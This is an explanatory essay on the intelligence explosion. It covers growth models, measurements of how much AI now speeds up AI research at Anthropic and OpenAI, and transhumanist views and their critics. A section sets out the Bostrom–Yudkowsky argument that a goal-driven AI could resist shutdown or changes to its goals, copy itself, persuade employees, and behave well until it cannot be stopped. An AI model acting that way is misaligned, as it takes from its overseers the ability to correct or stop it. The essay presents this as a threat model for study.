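Some ways of improving AI are much faster than others. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, while better methods for the main stage of training a model would take months. An AI might take only seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it, such as its instructions and tools. But if the model itself never changes, these quick improvements will probably run out soon.

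Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. If every generation needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the AI researchers were. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody knows how much these approaches can shorten the time between generations. They could shorten it a great deal without bringing it close to zero, and Ord thinks that getting arbitrarily close to zero is highly unlikely.

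What happens once the generation time stops falling depends on the gains. If each generation adds the same amount, ability rises in a straight line. If each adds the same percentage, growth is exponential, and if the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but still finite. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible, and describes how such an explosion might unfold:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
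2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generations get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and ability rises faster than exponentially.
3. Generations reach roughly their shortest possible length. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it reaches a plateau.

An equation with a singularity might fit the second phase very well but would stop fitting in the third, possibly long before AI reached its ceiling.

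### Possible ceilings

A small change to the equation for exponential growth produces a plateau:

*dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)*

The number *K* is the ceiling on ability. When ability is 1% of *K*, it grows 99% as fast as it would without a ceiling, so the difference is hard to notice. At half of *K*, it grows half as fast as it would without a ceiling. Growth almost stops as ability approaches *K*, which produces an S-curve. Ord makes a similar change to equations for faster growth.

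The ceiling could come from several places:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Energy and matter are limited. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than the laws of physics allow.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program that used the same computing power.
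- The available training data may not contain what a system needs to learn certain skills.
- The first AI in the series may have a weakness that its successors inherit, which stops progress before any of these other limits matters.

Expanding into space would not allow exponential growth to continue forever. Sandberg points out that a civilization cannot expand faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth.

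Some physical limits are so high that they would matter little at first. Sandberg calculates that a one-kilogram object about a meter across could physically store at most roughly 10⁴³ bits. Limits on chips, algorithms and data could take effect much sooner. A system might therefore stop improving well short of perfect rationality, and different projects could stop at different levels. Even if a ceiling exists, it could be slightly above human ability or a billion times higher.

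### Why the choice of measure matters

A quantity can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. One common measure of reliability is mean time between failures, which is how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. Another is the percentage of tasks it gets right. For a system that does one task an hour, they compare as follows:

| Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
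|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

If the system becomes perfect at these tasks on a certain date, the first measure has a singularity on that date and the second reaches 100%, though both describe the same system. Ord compares this to a black hole's event horizon, which looked like a singularity in the original equations until physicists showed that the apparent singularity came from their choice of coordinates.

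He gives the same warning about the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably do the kinds of computer work in the test at any length, but it might still be unable to learn from experience, or be worse than people at work that the test does not include.

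Other changes of measure matter less. Chalmers's point about scales of intelligence applies to exponential growth, which becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But if a quantity rises to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. Researchers looking for a singularity can therefore use either scale, but they have to check whether the measure can go to infinity while important abilities stay the same.

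### Recognizing an explosion from early data

In the simple equation with exponent *r*, a rising growth rate implies a singularity, but this isn't true of all growth. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Its ability then grows roughly as *e* to the power of 0.05*t*², where *t* is the time in months. This is eventually faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite at any finite time.

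Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because growth could always change later. He recommends tracking how fast ability is growing, how fast generation times are falling, and how much further they could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

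Chance also makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues modeled improvements that arrive at random, but more often as ability rises. The randomness did not change whether an explosion would happen, but it replaced the single date with a range. Even for an observer who knew every number in the model, the typical error would shrink only in proportion to the remaining wait. If a forecast of ten months had a typical error of four months, a later forecast of ten days would have a typical error of about four days.

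## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI already helps people build better AI, but the help does not yet seem strong enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tentatively reached this conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They also found signs that the help is getting stronger and think it could be strong enough soon.

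They were looking for self-sustaining acceleration, their term for AI progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because improvements might get harder to find too quickly.

### Three factors and a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a bakery with 1% more staff bakes 0.5% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to staff is 0.5. The loop has three factors of this kind:

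1. The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become, over the long run, for each 1% of growth in research effort. Algorithms are twice as efficient if developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
2. The effect of capability on research is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable and does more of the work.
3. The effect of efficiency on capability is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are more efficient.

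Acceleration sustains itself if the three multiply to more than 1. In that case, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to better AI, then to more research, and then to a further efficiency gain of more than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The remaining factor therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

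Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient and the next model scores 4.5 points higher. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research becomes almost twice as productive. With a return to research of 1, research productivity has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace, so progress is roughly steady. If each point adds only 9%, research becomes about 1.5 times as productive, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

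Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a productivity gain of 9% a point for the period since coding agents arrived. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

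### How uncertain each number is

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enough to reverse the conclusion. If research effort triples every year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | The main stage of training, for the largest models | 18% |
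| 3 times | The main stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies do not publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

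Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of efficiency on capability the best-measured of the three. They estimated it by assuming that better algorithms help a model as much as an equivalent increase in the computing power used to train it. But some algorithms help only very large models. An AI that invented one of these might gain little until its developer had bigger computers.

The estimate of how capability affects research is the least certain. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point figure is for Claude Opus 4.8. Staff also estimated their own productivity, which people do badly. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

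METR's own trials with open-source programmers found much smaller effects. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later study (METR 2026), tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the study may have missed the programmers and tasks that AI helps most.

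Even if engineers' output did rise fourfold, research output would rise by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. So 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. But the effect seems to be rising, and it may be considerably larger for the latest points than for the early ones.

### Improving at algorithms but not at other work

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which help with the rest of the economy. AI might find faster and faster ways to train models that are excellent at programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at managing a construction site or settling a dispute between employees. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, because a computer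 can check an algorithm's speed immediately.

An acceleration in one part of AI research could spread to others. An AI searching for faster algorithms might discover how to learn from a few examples, which would help it with nearly everything. But the acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process 1,000 times as efficient, training would still need just over half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

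### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI does extremely well on research tasks with a clear score. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a test in which Claude tries to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not show how much faster Anthropic could train its real models.

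Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

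In both of these tests, a score told the agents whether they were getting closer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed this help with what they call a shadow evaluation:

1. They found two strong papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, NeurIPS, but had not yet made public.
2. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, without the paper or its findings.
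3. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web.
4. The original researchers reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for running the model. Other AI programs reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

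Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But these biases are unlikely to explain why the agents ignored explicit page limits or stopped with so much money left. The result is good evidence about agents in the summer of 2026 but weaker evidence about later models.

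Ordinary users can now see a weak version of the loop. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) reports asking a commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could in its environment. He writes that it did so from a single instruction and then made some improvements when he asked. The new model was far less capable than the one that built it. Conitzer thinks there is less direct evidence that AI can build a better successor on its own than for the dangers of AI hacking.

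### From more code to better models

Gains from AI tend to shrink between the first stage of a project and the finished product. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work. Writing the code faster does little to speed up these steps.

Figures from Anthropic fit this pattern, although they cover different periods and measure different things:

| What changed | Compared with | Size of the change |
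|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4 times |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | The rate before October 2025 | About 1.9 times |

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the company can now write code faster than people can review it. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). "Led" means it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.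 It did none of the measured tasks entirely on its own.

OpenAI also reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

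A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report on the "jagged frontier", gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models might not account for the whole rise. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

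People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the main stage of training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the researchers' recollections, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas, the part of the work where it had been weakest.

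### What a doubled pace says about the loop

The last figure for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of the loop so far. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

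METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

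A company's progress can double in speed without the loop sustaining itself. Suppose Cunningham and colleagues' three factors multiply to 0.5. Each point of progress that comes from people and new computers then leads to another half point through the loop, which leads to a quarter of a point, and so on. The total is two points, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. If staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, the pace eventually settles as follows:

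| Product of the three factors | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | About 3 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

By this calculation, METR's 1.9 corresponds to a product of about 0.47. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point gives slightly under 0.6, so two very different methods give similar results, both well below 1. But a stronger loop takes time to have its full effect, so if AI began to help substantially only in the past year, the pace so far would understate the loop's strength.

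In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If he means the same product, its value was between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should have sped up progress by at most about 25%. METR's later finding is evidence against a loop that weak, at least at Anthropic.

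OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, only 15% less. But the two periods overlap, which makes any acceleration look smaller.

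Outsiders cannot check much of METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the findings harder to verify, but argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to speed up too. He also says that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

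### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

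Most of the researchers expected AI to progress from assisting programmers, to handling parts of a research project, to running whole projects, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who know more about the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

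The sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews therefore record the views of some well-informed people but don't measure how common those views are in the field.

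Twenty of them gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for their own use, and a fifth expected public release. The first prediction has already proved important. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included.

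Forecasts vary just as widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### Whether bottlenecks will hold the loop back

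The need for human judgment is the clearest bottleneck at present. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments but could not tell when an idea had failed or when a question needed a better test. Favaro and Clark reply that most AI progress comes from many small improvements, which require less judgment than breakthroughs. They add that even if AI never learns to choose good research directions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them while AI did the rest.

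Anthropic also sees signs that Claude's judgment is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had made an unhelpful choice, and asked Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the person's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But the models still fall well short of people's best decisions. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

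Checking the work is a related problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human reviewers still need to look for the rest, and they may struggle to keep up as agents write more.

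Computing power could become a tighter limit as these problems ease. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If agents propose ten times as many experiments but the computers can run only twice as many, most will have to wait. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep their agents for three months. Their answers are hypothetical, but they seem to find it harder to do without computing than without colleagues.

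Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% leaves out one way around this limit. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computers and data, so the loop could sustain itself with a smaller gain in research productivity. This takes longer because companies have to build data centers. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 US data center projects were canceled because of local opposition. Companies could also choose to go slower. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed.

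Data may matter more to the loop than the usual description suggests. Some researchers argue that most improvements attributed to better algorithms come from better training data. Developers can remove bad text from a dataset only once, but they can keep creating new exercises for models to practice on, and AI may be able to help create them.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Anthropic also removed much of the analysis. The evidence that the loop is strengthening is good for well-defined tasks, where success rates and model scores are both rising quickly, but much weaker for choosing research questions and judging the answers.

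Companies could directly measure the least certain of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors by giving a more capable model to randomly chosen research teams, leaving the other teams with the old one, and comparing the teams' progress.

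## The hopes and dangers transhumanists attach to the Singularity, and their critics

Transhumanists who expect machines to surpass people disagree about whether that would be good. Ray Kurzweil thinks people will merge with the machines and live much longer. Hans Moravec thought machines would take over from people and was content with that. Vernor Vinge predicted the end of the human era. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky see enormous possible benefits but think people may not survive to enjoy them unless researchers first learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

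### Merger, succession or the end of the human era

In 2001 Kurzweil called the Singularity "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". Faruque quotes this remark in *Immortality through AI?* (2026) and describes the hopes behind it. Kurzweil wants people to stay healthy until biotechnology can repair their bodies, and then to live until tiny robots can maintain them indefinitely. He calls this "a bridge to a bridge to a bridge". He also expects that people who have merged with machines will be able to remove fears and habits they cannot change now.

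Kurzweil's hope of survival depends on gradually replacing the brain with electronics rather than copying it. He thinks you would survive having your brain replaced one small part at a time, because the brain constantly replaces its own proteins anyway. But he accepts that a complete electronic copy of your brain made while you are still alive, which he calls "You 2", would be a different person, since the two of you would immediately start having different experiences.

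But both procedures could produce exactly the same electronic brain. If you survive only the gradual one, your survival depends on an unbroken history as well as on the pattern of information in your brain. This view is consistent, but it counts against Kurzweil's earlier claim that people could become immortal by making frequent backups, because a backup switched on after your death would be another You 2.

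Moravec was less concerned with keeping existing people alive. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he imagined humanity being "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". He regarded the machines as descendants who would carry on human culture, and he thought people could join them by uploading their minds. The comparison with children is comforting only if the machines inherit something we value. Parents also expect to die before their children anyway, whereas a machine takeover might kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades.

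Vinge began his 1993 essay by predicting that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". He thought humanity might become extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening possibility. The new world might still need minds of roughly human ability to run devices or serve as parts of larger minds. Some might be very like people, but so single-minded that we would now consider them mentally ill.

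The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that people would become their own successors and be kind to anyone who stayed unaltered. Even then, he saw a problem with immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, while one that kept growing might eventually feel no connection with the person it had once been. Kurzweil faces this difficulty too, because gradual change can preserve continuity at every step and still leave almost nothing of the original.

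Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, which improves people instead of replacing them, would be safer, but he decided he could not be sure. Enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and they would still have the aggressive instincts humans evolved. He thought a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the bleakest warnings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that in the face of an intelligence explosion "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". In a 2008 essay on global risks, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". They disagree with Kurzweil mainly about when the dangers must be dealt with. Kurzweil expects people to deal with them as the technology develops, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky think humanity might not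 survive its first serious mistake.

### Why a wrong goal is more dangerous in a general system

When a narrow program has the wrong goal, people can usually correct it. Suppose a grocery company sets its route planner to use as little fuel as possible but forgets to include delivery times. The ice cream arrives melted, customers complain, and the manager adds the missing instruction. The program cannot interfere because it can only put the stops in order.

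A strong AI with the same goal could do much more. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that this could lead to catastrophe has five steps:

1. Intelligence does not determine goals. A machine could be brilliant at finding ways to save fuel without caring about anything else. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. People find it hard to state everything they want. The grocery company left out delivery times by accident, and a longer list of instructions would probably leave out something else.
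3. Very different goals provide the same reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and resist changes. The machine cannot save fuel if the manager turns it off or gives it another goal.
4. A machine that can plan in every domain can act on these reasons. It might copy itself to other computers, earn money or persuade employees to help. It might also behave well until nobody could stop it.
5. If the machine plans better than the people who oppose it, they may get no chance to correct their mistake.

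Bostrom became less confident over time that a superintelligence would share its makers' values. In 1998 he gave the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches". He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He thought a superintelligence would share those values unless its makers made a serious mistake. Much of his 2014 book is about how easy it would be to make that mistake.

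The argument shows that a catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but developers do not choose goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward them for helping people, which may give the models goals fairly close to ours. The third step also applies much more to a machine that pursues one outcome for years than to one that answers a question and stops. The fifth step requires the machine to have a large advantage. If several AI systems had similar abilities and different goals, people might be able to use some of them to stop another.

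Vinge argued that developers could not rely on fixed rules to prevent the problem, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than one without them, and competition would favor the dangerous machines. This is true of some rules but not all. Buyers may prefer a safer machine even if the rules limit it in some ways, just as they want brakes on a car even though brakes add weight.

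I. J. Good had required that his ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people would want this advice to keep the machine docile, and they could trust it only if the machine was docile already. Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good later became more pessimistic. He had claimed that human "survival" depended on the machine, but in a 1998 autobiographical note he suspected that the word should have been "extinction".

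A modern version of Good's hope, popular among people who work on AI safety in and around the leading companies, is that AI will do the research on how to keep more advanced AI safe. Conitzer thinks getting some help from AI is sensible, but sees a contradiction in handing over all of the work. People would still have to build the AI that did the research and give it the right goals. That would be their last piece of safety work, and he doubts they can do it well without a clear idea of what they are preparing for.

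In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that people had been imagining three different levels of outcome:

- AI becomes much better at what it does today, such as hacking and proving theorems, but mostly stays inside computers.
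- AI acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but people can still understand its reasoning.
- AI thinks in ways that people cannot follow at all, so they cannot even give it useful feedback.

Better computer security would help a lot at the first level but might be useless at the third. He compares asking people for guidance at the third level to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

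In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil believed that no purely technical defense would work against "unfriendly" strong AI, because a greater intelligence could always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. He thought people could defend themselves against other dangerous technologies, such as engineered viruses, by developing better ones. For strong AI, he trusted an open market, where developers would improve AI in small steps and people could reject what they did not like. He also expected AI to become part of our bodies and brains, so it would share our values because "it will be us".

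The market would help with faults that customers notice, such as rudeness, but not with a machine that behaved well until it was powerful. The merger of humans and machines may also come too late. Kurzweil expects human-level machines by 2029 but high-capacity links to the brain only in the 2030s, so by his forecast strong AI would exist for some years before people could merge with it.

### The harm that narrow systems can do

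Narrow systems can also be extremely dangerous. In September 1983 an automated Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches and reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors so. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company described changing a program that designed safe medicines so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

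In both cases the program could not cause harm without human action. Petrov could doubt the alarm, and someone would have had to make the poisons in a laboratory. Connecting the warning system directly to the missiles would have removed this protection without making the system any more general. Narrow AI can therefore contribute to a catastrophe when people misuse it, trust it too much or give it too much power. A strong AI might also try to prevent people from correcting it.

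### Singularitarians who wanted to hasten it

Some transhumanists once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the Singularity. It later meant an activist who tried to bring about the Singularity. Kurzweil uses it more loosely, for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

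Yudkowsky was the most enthusiastic of the activists. In 1998, when he was about 19, he wrote that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. He believed that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding and following them. He thought that a superintelligence that exterminated humanity would have reasons so good that its victims would agree if they were intelligent enough to understand them. He also advised programmers not to give an AI fixed goals, because it might interpret them in unexpected ways.

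In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, partly to bring about the Singularity sooner. Within about eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence would automatically make a machine benevolent, and he turned to Friendly AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

He reversed his conclusion when he gave up the premise that intelligence leads to goodness. If the premise is true, people whom a superintelligence could have saved die in every year of delay, but if it is false, hurrying could kill everyone. He had seen the second possibility in 1998, when he admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary. But even if moral questions have true answers, a machine might know them and still not care, so those answers would not make it safe.

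### Doubts within the movement

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from about a dozen writers and scientists, many of them transhumanists. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow and, if it did, whether it would transform the world within days or weeks.

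More doubted that fast thinking would be enough. He pointed out that people already had human-level intelligence but had not yet used it to make themselves much smarter. Without better ideas about intelligence, machines that thought at high speed might do no better. He also argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change anything, and would have to work mostly at their pace. He gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades before they reorganized their work enough to become clearly more productive.

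The evidence since then supports his second doubt better than his first. AI now surpasses the best people in parts of mathematics, though it can't yet do everything people can. In that field, at least, it didn't stay at the human level for long. But its economic effects have appeared much more slowly than its mathematical results.

Hanson objected most to Vinge's claim that the future beyond the Singularity was unknowable. He argued that goldfish cannot understand people because they apparently cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of computing, economics and the mind that apply to many kinds of intelligence. Hanson asked Vinge to disavow the phrase "an opaque wall across the future" because it discouraged clever people from thinking about that future.

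The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether very intelligent machines would take control of everything people care about. He noted that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. He also suggested that machines might want a niche that people do not occupy, much as humans and bacteria both flourish on Earth. Bostrom's later work on shared intermediate goals partly answers these points, since a machine with no interest in power for its own sake might still seek energy and materials that people also need. The comparison with bacteria is also limited, because they flourish beside humans partly because we cannot get rid of them.

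Anders Sandberg doubted that the first group to develop superintelligence would dominate everyone else. The United States was the first country with nuclear weapons but could not stop others from building them. He thought a group could dominate only if it had a technology that nobody could resist, hide from or copy. It would also have to detect its rivals' projects and be willing to use its power against them.

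Alexander Chislenko, a researcher on software and AI, was suspicious of trends. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Futurists had been excited first about population growth, then energy use, then space travel and then computing power. Each time, he wrote, they had concentrated on the quantity that was about to peak.

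### The Singularity as a religious belief

Critics outside the movement most often say that the Singularity is a religious idea in technical language. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that it was "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil replied that he based his predictions on data about the growth of computing.

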